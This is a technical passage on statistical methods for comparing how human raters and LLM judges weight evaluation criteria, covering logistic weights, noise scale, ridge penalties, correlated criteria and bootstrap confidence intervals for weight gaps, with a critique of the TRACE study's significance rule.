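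Ties in the overall verdict need a rule too. Suppose that people compare 100 pairs in which one response is clearer, and they pick the clearer one 60 times, the other one 20 times, and call 20 ties. A judge that has to choose picks the clearer one 70 times, so its weight is ln(70/30) = 0.85. The human weight depends on what happens to the ties:

| Treatment of human ties | Human weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|
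| Drop them | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| Count each as half a vote for each response | 0.85 | 0 |
| Ordinal model with "tie" as the middle outcome | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Dropping ties removes the cases where clarity made no difference to the human, which exaggerates clarity's weight. It is best to give the human and the judge the same options. TRACE uses only pairs with a clear human preference, so its human weights don't reflect cases where people were undecided.

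Judges often reverse their verdict when the responses swap places, and these cases can change the weights even more. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the clearer response both times in 50 pairs and the less clear one both times in 10. In the other 40, it picks whichever response comes first. If the analyst discards the 40 inconsistent pairs, the clarity weight is ln(50/10) = 1.61. If the analyst instead enters each order as a separate verdict and includes an intercept, the weight is 1.10 and the intercept is −1.10. Discarding the pairs makes the judge look much more sensitive to clarity than it is, because the remaining pairs are those where clarity, or something else, outweighed position.

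It also means that the judge's weights and the human weights no longer come from the same pairs. This could matter a great deal in TRACE. The paper reports each judge's accuracy both with unusable and inconsistent verdicts counted as wrong and with them left out. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of verdicts that are usable and consistent. For chat, this is 88 percent for GPT-5 mini but only 30 percent for Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small model fine-tuned for judging. The paper doesn't report whether the regressions included the inconsistent verdicts. Entering both orders keeps every pair with usable verdicts in the analysis, but the confidence intervals have to allow for the dependence between the two rows from each pair.

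### Standardization and ridge penalties

Many analysts standardize the criterion scores by dividing each column by its standard deviation before fitting. A raw weight measures how much a criterion matters when the responses differ on it. Standardizing turns this into a measure of how much the criterion contributes over the whole set of pairs. Suppose that clarity and visual presentation both have a raw weight of 1.0, but the responses differ on clarity in 90 percent of pairs and on visual presentation in only 10 percent. If each difference is equally likely to favor either response, the standardized weights are about 0.95 for clarity and 0.32 for visual presentation.

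Standardizing multiplies the human weight and the judge's weight on a criterion by the same number, so it can't change which weight is larger, but it can change which criterion has the largest gap between them. Raw weights are easier to carry over to a new set of pairs, where differences in visual presentation may be more common.

A ridge penalty discourages large weights. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood alone, the software maximizes

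log-likelihood − (λ/2)(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₖ²)

where a larger λ pulls the weights harder toward zero. The penalty keeps weights finite when a criterion predicts every verdict, and steadies them when there are few pairs. Some widely used software applies it by default with λ = 1, so an analyst may use one without knowing it. In the 100-pair example it has these effects:

| λ | Human: clarity, correctness | Judge J: clarity, correctness | Clarity gap |
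|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.02, 0.92 | 0.92, 2.02 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 1.80, 0.77 | 0.77, 1.80 | −1.03 |
| 10 | 1.11, 0.42 | 0.42, 1.11 | −0.68 |

When the aim is to compare weights, every rater should have the same λ, as small as the data allow. A common way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out verdicts, but doing this separately for each rater can create a gap between raters who agree. For example, if it gave λ = 1 for the human and λ = 10 for a judge with exactly the same verdicts, the judge would show a clarity gap of −0.69. The scores should also be standardized, because otherwise the penalty falls harder on a criterion whose scores rarely vary.

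### Correlated criteria

Regression separates two criteria by using the response pairs in which they disagree, so it has little data to use when they almost always agree. For example, if two criteria scored −1 or 1 have a correlation of 0.93, they favor the same response in about 96 of 100 pairs and different responses in only about four.

If the human picks the clearer sample in three of the four pairs, the clarity weight exceeds the correctness weight by ln(3/1) = 1.10. If the human had decided one of those three the other way, the two weights would be equal. Changing that one verdict lowers the clarity weight by 0.55 and raises the correctness weight by 0.55, without changing their sum, which is estimated from the 96 other pairs. Gaps on correlated criteria therefore tend to come in pairs with opposite signs. J's gaps of −1.10 and +1.10 have the same pattern, but they are based on 40 conflicts.

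Correlations this high occur in practice. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult questions with those of a baseline model. Judges rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

Some of this may be real, since a stronger model tends to write answers that are better in most respects. But the judges gave all five ratings and the overall verdict in a single response, so a favorable general impression could have raised every rating. When Feuer and colleagues had judges rate one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. TRACE's scorer rates five criteria per request, so the same effect could occur there.

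When two criteria are strongly correlated, more data of the same kind improves the weight estimates only slowly. Finding pairs in which the criteria conflict is more efficient, as is creating them by editing a response to improve one quality but not the other. If neither is possible, the analyst can merge the criteria or report the sum of their weights. A ridge penalty also makes the estimates look stable, but it splits the weight almost evenly between near-duplicate criteria, regardless of which one the rater cares about.

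### Whether the weights describe the rater

Regression software returns weights even for random verdicts. The basic check is to fit the weights on some of the pairs and use them to predict the rater's verdicts on the rest. Dunlap and colleagues measured VibeCheck's accuracy on users' votes this way and found it was about 60 percent, only somewhat better than a coin flip. Perfect prediction is unrealistic because people are inconsistent and differ from one another, as the engineers and developers in TRACE did.

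Accuracy is a weak test of the weights' size. In the 100-pair example, the human's weights of 2.02 and 0.92 predict 87 of the verdicts, but so does any other pair of positive weights in which clarity has the larger one, such as 5.0 and 0.1. Log loss does differ between these two pairs. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual verdict, and lower is better. The first pair has a log loss of 0.34 and the second has 0.65, only slightly better than the 0.69 from giving every verdict a probability of 0.5.

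A further check is whether a weighted sum is the right formula. Mittal and colleagues list the absence of interactions between criteria as a limitation of TRACE. The standard remedy is to add the product of two criterion scores to the regression, but with paired data this doesn't work. Swapping the responses reverses both scores and leaves their product unchanged, whereas the log-odds should reverse. A plain product therefore acts as a kind of position bias. A term that does reverse is

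clarity × (1 − |correctness|)

which equals the clarity score when the responses are tied on correctness and zero otherwise. A rater who uses clarity only to break ties would have a large weight on this term and a weight near zero on clarity itself.

With absolute scores, the regression can include ordinary squares and products of the criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues used these to measure what they call schematic adherence, the share of variance in a judge's overall scores that its own criterion scores explain. They fitted a linear regression of the overall score on the five criterion scores, then a polynomial regression that adds the square of each score and the product of each pair. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

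| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

The polynomial raises R² by only 0.02 to 0.04, even though it has 15 more terms and can't fit the same data worse. So these judges' verdicts show little sign of squared effects or two-way interactions, and a weighted sum captures most of what the criterion scores can explain. R² varies far more across judges, from 0.10 to 0.74. For comparison, the average correlation between people's judgments and a weighted sum of the cues was 0.80 in Karelaia and Hogarth, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.64. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are weak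 evidence about current judges.

Low values, which Feuer and colleagues interpret as a failure to follow the rubric, could have other causes. Their prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task, so a judge that put accuracy first in mathematics and style first in fiction would be following instructions, but a single set of weights for all 500 questions would fit its ratings poorly. Fitting separate weights for each type of question would show how much of the unexplained variance comes from these shifts in weighting. Failures to extract a rating from the judge's output may also contribute, because Feuer and colleagues recorded them as "no preference". These failures affected 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings in the two settings without reasoning that the table appears to cover, but under 0.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's.

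A high schematic adherence also doesn't mean that a judge has good priorities, since the regression can assign any weights, including negative ones. In the 100-pair example, it is 0.59 for both the human and J, although J has the wrong weights, and only 0.21 for K, which has the human's priorities. Schematic adherence is useful as a warning about how much of a rater's behavior the weights leave out. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses it this way. The paper takes √(1 − R²), which is 0.95 for the least predictable judge and 0.51 for the most predictable, as a measure of how far influences outside the rubric can move a judge's scores, and compresses the scores and adds noise accordingly.

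The fit has to be measured on individual verdicts. When the 2025 study converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the linear R² rose to 0.998 and the polynomial R² to 1.000. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels most of the noise in each model's score. Each ranking also covers only about a dozen models, so if the regression used one data point per model, the polynomial's 21 coefficients could fit any ranking perfectly.

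## Putting human and judge weights on a common scale

In the 100-pair example, judge K's weights are smaller than the human's only because K is noisier. Comparing two raters' priorities therefore requires separating the importance each gives a criterion from how consistently each decides.

### A weight is a ratio

A logistic weight β equals w/s, where w is how much the rater cares about the criterion and s is the rater's noise scale. Verdicts don't determine w and s separately, because multiplying every w and the noise by the same positive number changes no verdict. For example, a rater with w's of 2 and 1 on two criteria and a noise scale of 1 is indistinguishable from a rater with w's of 4 and 2 and a noise scale of 2.

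With H for the human and J for any judge, the gap on a criterion is therefore

w_J/s_J − w_H/s_H = (w_J − w_H)/s_J + w_H(1/s_J − 1/s_H)

The part containing w_J − w_H comes from differences in priorities. The rest comes from differences in noise and remains even when the priorities are identical. If the judge is noisier, this remainder has the opposite sign to the human weight, so the judge seems to underweight everything people like and overweight everything they dislike.

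Linear regression on absolute scores avoids this because noise in the scores doesn't change the slopes on average. Ordinal regression has the same problem as logistic regression.

Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, brought the problem to sociologists' attention with data on the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8 percent and a woman's by about 4 percent, a statistically significant difference that looked like discrimination. But the women's coefficients on every other variable were also smaller, ranging from 25 to 86 percent of the men's. Once Allison allowed unmeasured influences to vary more among women, the difference for articles was no longer significant.

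Researchers who study consumer choice met the same problem earlier, and in 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for it. Some researchers later argued that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is "a pure scale effect", meaning that some people choose more randomly than others, which moves all of a person's weights up or down together (reported by Fiebig and colleagues, 2010, in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*).

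### Judge K in whole numbers

To get exact figures for K, suppose that its 20 random reversals fall on 12 easy pairs and 8 conflicts. Among the easy pairs, K reverses 11 of the human's 57 choices of the better sample and 1 of the other 3. Among the conflicts, it reverses 6 of the 30 choices of the clearer sample and 2 of the other 10. K then picks the better sample in 47 of 60 easy pairs and the clearer one in 26 of 40 conflicts, so

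clarity + correctness = ln(47/13) = 1.29

clarity − correctness = ln(26/14) = 0.62

and its weights are 0.95 and 0.33, against the human's 2.02 and 0.92. The gaps are −1.07 and −0.59. K appears to underweight both criteria, although it has no priorities of its own.

K keeps 47 percent of the human's clarity weight but only 36 percent of the correctness weight. A judge that reverses a fifth of its verdicts can't be more than about 80 percent predictable, so its log-odds can't go much above ln(80/20) = 1.39, however clear the case. This limit affects the easy pairs most, and the correctness weight depends on how much more decisive the verdicts are on easy pairs than on conflicts, so that weight shrinks more. Logistic noise, by contrast, shrinks both weights by the same factor. A judge with the human's priorities and twice the noise scale would have half the human's weights, 1.01 for clarity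 and 0.46 for correctness, and would pick the better sample in about 49 of the 60 easy pairs and the clearer one in about 25 of the 40 conflicts.

### Steady preferences that count as noise

The noise includes even preferences that a rater applies with perfect consistency, if no criterion covers them. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, shows that omitting a variable shrinks the remaining coefficients even if it is unrelated to all of them. When the omitted variable x₂ is uncorrelated with x₁, the estimated coefficient is approximately

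b₁ = β₁ √3.29 / √(3.29 + β₂² var(x₂))

where 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. In Mood's simulations, a variable with a true coefficient of 1 got an average estimate of 0.84 when the regression left out an equally important one, and 0.61 when the missing one had twice the effect.

Suppose a judge strongly prefers answers with many headings, but no criterion covers headings, and headings are unrelated to clarity or correctness. Omitting headings wouldn't distort the judge's weights in a linear regression, but in a logistic regression it lowers the weights on every listed criterion. Running the judge again won't reveal the cause, because the judge will give the same verdicts. Repeated runs do reveal K, because if each run reverses a new random fifth of the verdicts, two runs will disagree on 32 percent of the pairs.

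### Five ways to compare

The remedies differ in what they assume and discard. This table shows each one applied to the three raters. Where there are two figures, the first is for clarity and the second is for correctness.

| Measure | Human | Judge J | Judge K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic weights | 2.02, 0.92 | 0.92, 2.02 | 0.95, 0.33 |
| Correctness weight ÷ clarity weight | 0.46 | 2.19 | 0.35 |
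| Unit-length weights | 0.91, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity to the human | 1 | 0.76 | 0.996 |
| Effect on the choice, in percentage points | 70, 20 | 20, 70 | 43, 13 |
| Noise scale in a joint model with the human | 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

**Ratios.** Dividing each weight by the same rater's weight on a reference criterion cancels the noise scale, since (w₁/s)/(w₂/s) = w₁/w₂. J's ratio of 2.19 is nearly five times the human's, while K's is close to the human's. K's ratio is still somewhat low because its reversals are not logistic noise, and adding more pairs would not correct this.

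Ratios can't show whether the human and the judge weight the reference criterion differently, and any such difference distorts all the other ratios. The choice of reference also changes the apparent size of a gap. With clarity as the reference, K's correctness ratio is 0.11 below the human's. With correctness as the reference, K's clarity ratio is 2.86 and the human's is 2.19, so K seems to overweight clarity by 0.67. Davis, Burton and Kragt found in two choice experiments that reported parameters vary with arbitrary decisions of this kind (*Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*). Ratios also become very unstable when the reference weight is near zero, so the reference should be a criterion to which every rater gives a clearly nonzero weight.

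**Unit-length weights.** Dividing each weight by the length of the rater's weight vector, √(β₁² + … + βₖ²), avoids choosing a reference. J's gaps become −0.49 and +0.49, and K's shrink to +0.03 and −0.09. However, a strong weight on one criterion lowers all the others. Suppose the human's weights on clarity, correctness and length are 2, 1 and 0, and a judge's are 2, 1 and 2, so they differ only on the length criterion. After the division, the human's weights are 0.89, 0.45 and 0, the judge's are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, and the judge seems to underweight clarity and correctness.

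### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity reduces the comparison to one number, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights:

cos θ = (β_H1β_J1 + … + β_HkβJk) / (length of β_H × length of β_J)

This measure is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when the two sets are unrelated, and −1 when one set is the exact reverse of the other. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) standardizes the cues, then uses the measure to compare language models with a court and with a bank.

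The cosine separates K from J, but J's 0.76 looks high for a judge with the human's priorities swapped. When both raters have only positive weights, the cosine can't fall below zero, so a moderately high value is weak evidence that they agree. The cosine also doesn't show which criterion accounts for a disagreement.

The units also matter. If the samples differed on clarity in only 9 percent of pairs, standardizing would multiply both raters' clarity weights by 0.3, and the cosine between the human and J would rise from 0.76 to 0.90. This increase would occur because clarity matters less in that set of pairs, even though neither rater had changed.

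Noise also affects the estimated cosine through estimation error. Suppose there are ten criteria, each weight has a standard error of 0.1, and the human's weights have a length of 1. A judge with the same true weights and equal noise would get an estimated cosine of about 0.91. With twice the noise, the judge's weights would be half as long, so the same errors would change their direction more and the cosine would fall to about 0.81. More data would bring both figures toward 1, but until then a ranking of judges by cosine partly reflects how consistent they are.

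### Effects on the probability of a choice

An average marginal effect measures how much a criterion changes the probability of a choice, instead of the log-odds. For a criterion with weight β, Mood gives it as

(1/n) Σ β pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for pair i. This is the average slope of the probability curve. For scores of −1 and 1, a direct comparison is easier to interpret: how much more often does a rater pick a sample when it is the clearer one, if correctness stays the same? The human picks a more correct sample 95 percent of the time if it is also clearer and 25 percent of the time if it isn't, so clarity is worth 70 points.

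Average marginal effects barely change when a regression leaves out an unrelated variable. In one of Mood's artificial data sets, adding such a variable raised the logistic coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01, but the average marginal effect only moved from 0.143 to 0.142. Average marginal effects are therefore useful for checking whether a rater's results depend on the list of criteria.

Average marginal effects don't remove a real difference in noise between raters. Randomly reversing a fifth of the verdicts multiplies every such effect by 0.6 on average, which preserves the proportions that logistic weights distort. In K's verdicts, the effect is 43 points for clarity and 13 for correctness, so K still seems to underweight both. Mood recommends average marginal effects for comparisons across groups, but that advice suits someone who wants to know how strongly a criterion affects outcomes, not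 why.

Some statisticians doubt that a remedy is needed. Kuha and Mills question the widespread belief that group comparisons of this kind are unsound, and Buis (2015) replied to Mood with a talk titled "Logistic regression: why we often can do what we think we can do". For judges, whether a remedy is needed depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing a judge to rank models cares how its verdicts respond to clarity, and K's verdicts respond less than the human's, so K's smaller weight is correct for that purpose. It misleads only when someone takes it as a difference in priorities and rewrites the judge's instructions to stress clarity.

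Probability effects also have a weakness, because each depends on the weights of the other criteria. If clarity and correctness both have a weight of 1, clarity has an effect of 38 percentage points. If the weight on correctness rises to 3, correctness determines the outcome of most pairs and clarity's effect falls to 10 points, although clarity's weight and the noise scale are unchanged.

### A joint model with two noise scales

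Allison's solution is to fit one regression to both raters' verdicts, with a single set of weights and an extra factor for the noise:

log-odds = (β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)(1 + δG)

G is 0 for the human's verdicts and 1 for the judge's, so 1 + δ is the human's noise scale divided by the judge's. If this model fits almost as well as two separate regressions, a difference in noise is enough to explain the gaps between their weights.

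For the human and K, the shared weights are 2.02 and 0.87, and K's noise scale is 2.2 times the human's. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much worse this model fits than one with separate weights, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. The value is 0.1 for K and 20.9 for J, so a difference in noise is enough to explain how K's verdicts differ from the human's, but explaining J's also requires different relative weights. Swait and Louviere's procedure then tests whether the noise scales differ, and for K they do, with a value of 8.5. These tests treat the two raters' verdicts on a pair as independent, which isn't quite right for a judge that copies the human. The method is still in use. *Understanding general practitioner and pharmacist preferences for pharmacogenetic testing in primary care* applied it to survey answers from 2023. Bridge, a model of human and judge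 ratings that a later section describes, also has a scale parameter.

A significant result doesn't show which criterion is responsible. To test correctness alone, the analyst has to assume that the human and the judge put the same underlying weight on at least one other criterion. With only two criteria, this amounts to using clarity as the reference in a ratio. Allison points out that the method can't detect a difference that is the same on every criterion. If a judge puts 40 percent less weight on everything, the difference shows up in the model as noise, regardless of sample size. Mood cites a related criticism by Williams that when several weights differ in the same direction, real differences can show up as noise in the test. Davis and colleagues repeat a warning that more elaborate models may still fail to separate scale from preferences.

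Models that combine the verdicts of many judges use the same device for a different purpose, to give noisier judges less influence on the final ranking. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each response a quality score q and each judge a noise scale σ, so that judge k prefers response i to response j with log-odds (qᵢ − qⱼ)/σₖ. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does much the same with a discrimination parameter, which is larger for more sensitive judges.

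Both models assume that all judges measure the same quality, so a judge with different priorities looks noisy. In the 100-pair example, fixing the weights at the human's gives J a noise scale of about 1.7, even though J's verdicts are exactly as predictable as the human's. These scales are useful for weighting a panel's votes, but dividing J's weights by its noise scale would not put J and the human on a common scale.

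Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict, so we can estimate their noise separately. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models each judge's log-odds directly, with one parameter for how strongly the judge responds to quality and another for the spread of the residuals. Replacing the single quality score with criteria makes this a linear regression, so random variation no longer shrinks the weights. But a judge that is overconfident on every pair has inflated log-odds, which inflate its weights, and human raters seldom give probabilities to compare with.

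For most comparisons, the joint model is the best starting point because it tests whether noise alone could explain the gaps. If noise can't explain them, unit-length weights show roughly where the raters differ, and ratios with two or three different references show which of those differences depend on the method.

### The sign of the gap

Noise can shrink a weight toward zero but can't reverse its sign, so it matters whether the two weights are on the same side of zero. The gap alone doesn't reveal this. A gap of +0.4 can arise in at least five ways:

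| Human weight | Judge weight | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Both like the quality, and the judge's weight is larger |
| 0 | 0.4 | The human is indifferent and the judge likes it |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | The human dislikes it and the judge likes it |
| −0.4 | 0 | The human dislikes it and the judge is indifferent |
| −0.8 | −0.4 | Both dislike it, and the judge's weight is smaller |

A judge with the same priorities as the human would produce the gap in the first row if it had half the human's noise, and the gap in the last row if it had twice as much. In the third row, the human and judge weights have opposite signs, which a difference in noise can't explain.

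TRACE subtracts raw logistic weights and calls every positive gap overweighting. It reports that developers in chat penalize "Code Explanation and Clarity", on which GPT-5 has a gap of +0.355. If the human weight is −0.20, GPT-5's weight is about +0.16, so it rewards explanations. If the human weight is −0.60, GPT-5's is about −0.25, so it also penalizes them, and extra noise in its judgments could account for the whole gap. The paper describes judges as favoring longer explanations while people prefer shorter ones, which is true of GPT-5 only if the human weight is between −0.355 and 0. Readers can't check this because the paper's list of significant gaps omits the human weights.

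Gaps in both directions are harder to attribute to noise. On code completions, GPT-5 has a gap of −0.50 on clarity and +0.57 on functional and logical alignment. If developers value both qualities, a noisier judge would have negative gaps on both, and a more consistent one would have positive gaps on both. But this argument also depends on knowing the human weights, because a noisier judge would have a positive gap on a quality that developers dislike.

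A comparison should show the human and judge weights next to every gap between them, with a margin of error for each weight, because an estimate close to zero can have the wrong sign by chance.

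## Building a confidence interval around one gap

The human's clarity weight of 2.02 depends on which 100 pairs were sampled. The human went against both criteria in 3 of the 60 easy pairs. If that count had been 5, the weight would be 1.75, and if it had been 1, the weight would be 2.59. This variation from one sample to the next is called sampling error. It also affects the judge's weight, so even raters with identical policies will show some gap.

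To measure sampling error, the analyst treats the pairs as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same assumption for test questions in general. Sampling error is then how much the estimate would vary from draw to draw.

### The standard error of a weight

A weight's standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the weight across such draws. Regression software gets it from the shape of the log-likelihood near its maximum. If the log-likelihood falls steeply as the weight moves away from its best value, few other values fit the data well, and the standard error is small. For logistic regression, the steepness is

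I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ

where xᵢ is the column of criterion scores for pair i and pᵢ is the predicted probability. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the inverse of I. A pair with a nearly certain verdict adds little, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Each easy pair contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and each conflict 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the 40 conflicts carry more information than the 60 easy pairs.

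With only two kinds of pairs, there is a shortcut. The standard error of log-odds computed from counts a and b is √(1/a + 1/b), which gives

easy pairs: √(1/57 + 1/3) = 0.59

conflicts: √(1/30 + 1/10) = 0.37

The clarity weight is half the sum of the two log-odds, so its standard error is ½√(0.59² + 0.37²) = 0.35. The correctness weight and both of J's weights have the same standard error. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 1.34 to 2.70 for the human's clarity weight and from 0.24 to 1.60 for J's.

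### The bootstrap

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent and that the estimates are roughly normal. The bootstrap replaces the second assumption with computation. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the procedure, which for a weight runs as follows:

1. Draw 100 pairs at random from the 100 in the data, with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
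2. Fit the regression to this resample and record the weight.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times, or 10,000 when accuracy matters.
4. Take the standard deviation of the recorded weights as the standard error, and the range of their middle 95 percent as the confidence interval.

More resamples make the interval's ends steadier, but they don't make up for a small sample. The recorded weights center on the original estimate, not on the true weight.

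Resampling can also fail when a weight depends on a handful of pairs. Hesterberg gives the example of a category with five observations, which some resamples leave out. "Visual Presentation" in TRACE's list for code edits could have this problem. The 100-pair example does have it, because about 5 percent of resamples contain none of the three easy pairs in which the human went against both criteria. In those resamples the human's weights are infinite. Applying the same small ridge penalty to both raters keeps the weights finite.

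Hesterberg's alternative keeps the criterion scores fixed and draws new verdicts from the fitted probabilities. This works for one rater but is risky for a gap, because drawing the human's and the judge's verdicts separately removes any tendency of the two to agree on the same pair, and the width of the gap's interval depends on that tendency.

### Resampling pairs, prompts or users

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data were drawn. If every pair comes from a different user and a different prompt, the unit to resample is the pair. When the judge sees a pair in both orders, the two verdicts on that pair stay together. If four models answered each prompt and the data contain all six pairs of their answers, the unit is the prompt. If 50 developers contributed ten pairs each, the unit is the developer, and each developer's ten pairs stay together.

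The choice matters because pairs from one source tend to be alike. A developer who cares a lot about clarity shows it in all ten pairs, so we learn less about developers in general from those ten pairs than from ten pairs by ten different developers. If the pairs' contributions to the estimate correlate at 0.2 within each developer, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be for independent pairs, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large. In real evaluations, Miller found that the standard error that allowed for grouping was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that asks each question in ten languages, and 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

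*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes resampling whole groups as the only procedure that applies to every model for grouped data, but repeats a warning to check the distribution of the resampled estimates before trusting the interval. The method needs a good number of groups. With five developers as the groups, the bootstrap standard error of a simple average is about 11 percent too small, and the percentile interval is narrower still.

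Mittal and colleagues used bootstrap intervals in TRACE but did not report the number of resamples or the unit they resampled. A developer can use a code editor extension like Copilot Arena many times a day, so a few heavy users may have supplied many of the completions. If so, resampling single completions would make the intervals too narrow.

### TRACE's rule for one judge and one criterion

TRACE flags a gap when the 95 percent interval for the judge's weight excludes the human weight. J's clarity interval runs from 0.24 to 1.60 and the human weight is 2.02, so TRACE's rule would flag the gap.

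The rule treats the human weight as a known number, but that weight is estimated from the same few hundred pairs. Pfister and Janczyk (2013) explain in *Confidence intervals for two sample means* that an interval built from one mean's standard error can test that mean against a fixed value, such as zero, but not against another sample's mean.

It is possible to work out how often the rule flags a gap that isn't there. Suppose that the two true weights are equal, both estimates have standard error σ, and the estimates correlate at r across samples. The variance of their difference is

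σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

so the standard deviation is σ√(2(1 − r)). The rule flags the gap when the difference is larger than 1.96σ in either direction. With Z a standard normal variable, the probability of this is

P(|Z| > 1.96 / √(2(1 − r)))

If the estimates are independent, r is 0 and the cutoff is 1.96/√2 = 1.386. Z exceeds that cutoff 17 percent of the time. If r is 0.5, the square root is 1, the cutoff is 1.96, and the false-flag rate is the intended 5 percent.

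| Correlation between the two estimates | False-flag rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.6% |

Psychologists know the 17 percent figure from research on replication. Spence and Stanley (*Prediction Interval*, 2016) simulated pairs of equally large studies of the same population and found that the first study's 95 percent interval contained the second study's mean only 83 to 84 percent of the time. Cheng, Li and Liu (*Limited Usefulness of Capture Procedure and Capture Percentage for Evaluating Reproducibility*, 2018) report that a large project to replicate cancer research wrongly expected 95 percent.

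The rate also changes when the standard errors differ. In simulations by Cheng and colleagues, the second study's interval contained the first study's estimate about 73 percent of the time when the second study was twice as large, and about 60 percent when it was four times as large. TRACE's rule would do equally badly if the judge's weight came from 2,000 pairs and the human weight from a separate set of 500. Researchers may be tempted to use this design because human labels cost much more than judge verdicts.

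In TRACE, the correlation is probably well below 0.5, because it depends on how much the judge and the developers agree beyond what the criteria predict, and they agree rather little. Where a judge's verdict did not change with the order of the responses, it matched the developer's choice in roughly 46 to 68 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the setting. For raters without a position bias, that corresponds to a correlation between verdicts of about −0.1 to 0.4. If the estimated weights correlate about as strongly, the rule's false-flag rate for one judge and one criterion is between about 8 and 18 percent, before adjusting for the number of tests.

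Some readers make the opposite mistake and treat two weights as equal whenever their intervals overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* reports that most scientists in a few informal polls did this. If the estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, requiring that the intervals not overlap lowers the false-flag rate to 0.6 percent, so this rule misses many real gaps.

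### The interval for the difference

The direct approach is to build the interval around the gap itself. Its standard error is

SE(gap) = √(SE_J² + SE_H² − 2r × SE_J × SE_H)

For J's clarity weight, treating the two estimates as independent gives the gap a standard error of √(0.35² + 0.35²) = 0.49. The 95% interval around the gap of −1.10 is then about −2.06 to −0.14, which excludes zero. A gap of 0.8 would pass TRACE's rule, which requires more than 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.69, but would fail the direct test, which requires more than 1.96 × 0.49 = 0.96.

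But J and the human are not independent. They give the same verdict on every easy pair, so an unusual set of easy pairs in the sample shifts both weights equally and does not change the gap. The counts give r = 0.82 and a standard error of 0.21, which narrows the interval to between −1.51 and −0.69. TRACE's rule is too strict here, since a gap of 0.5 with the same standard error would pass the direct test but fail the rule.

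Pfister and Janczyk show the same effect with five pairs of made-up ratings, whose means are 4.2 and 6.2. If the ratings come from ten different people, the difference of 2.0 has a margin of ±2.40, so it could be chance. If five people gave two ratings each, the margin is ±0.88, because nearly everyone's rating rose by about the same amount.

The analyst doesn't have to calculate r. The bootstrap accounts for it as long as both regressions use the same resample:

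1. Draw a resample of pairs, or of users or prompts, and keep the criterion scores, the human verdict and the judge's verdict for each pair together.
2. Fit the human regression and the judge's regression to this resample.
3. Subtract the human weight from the judge's weight and record the gap.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the recorded gaps.

The gap is flagged if the interval excludes zero. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for average scores, where simple formulas exist, but makes an exception for complicated estimators. A difference between two logistic weights can reasonably be counted as one of these, especially after rescaling.

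An analyst who wants to compare priorities should convert the weights to ratios or unit-length weights in every resample, between the second and third steps, and take the interval of the difference between those. Without this rescaling, even the direct test flags Judge K's clarity gap, which comes only from noise, because the raw gap's interval runs from about −1.74 to −0.40.

A single regression can do the same job for raw weights. The analyst stacks the human's and the judge's verdicts in one table, with two rows per pair, and adds an indicator D that is 0 in the human's rows and 1 in the judge's:

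log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + D(γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + … + γₖxₖ)

Each β is a human weight, and each γ is a gap. The estimates are identical to those from two separate regressions if every criterion has its own γ and there is no ridge penalty. The default standard errors treat the two rows of a pair as independent, which again gives 0.49 for J. Clustered standard errors add up each pair's rows before measuring how much the pairs vary, which gives the correct 0.21. If each user contributed several pairs, the clusters should be users.

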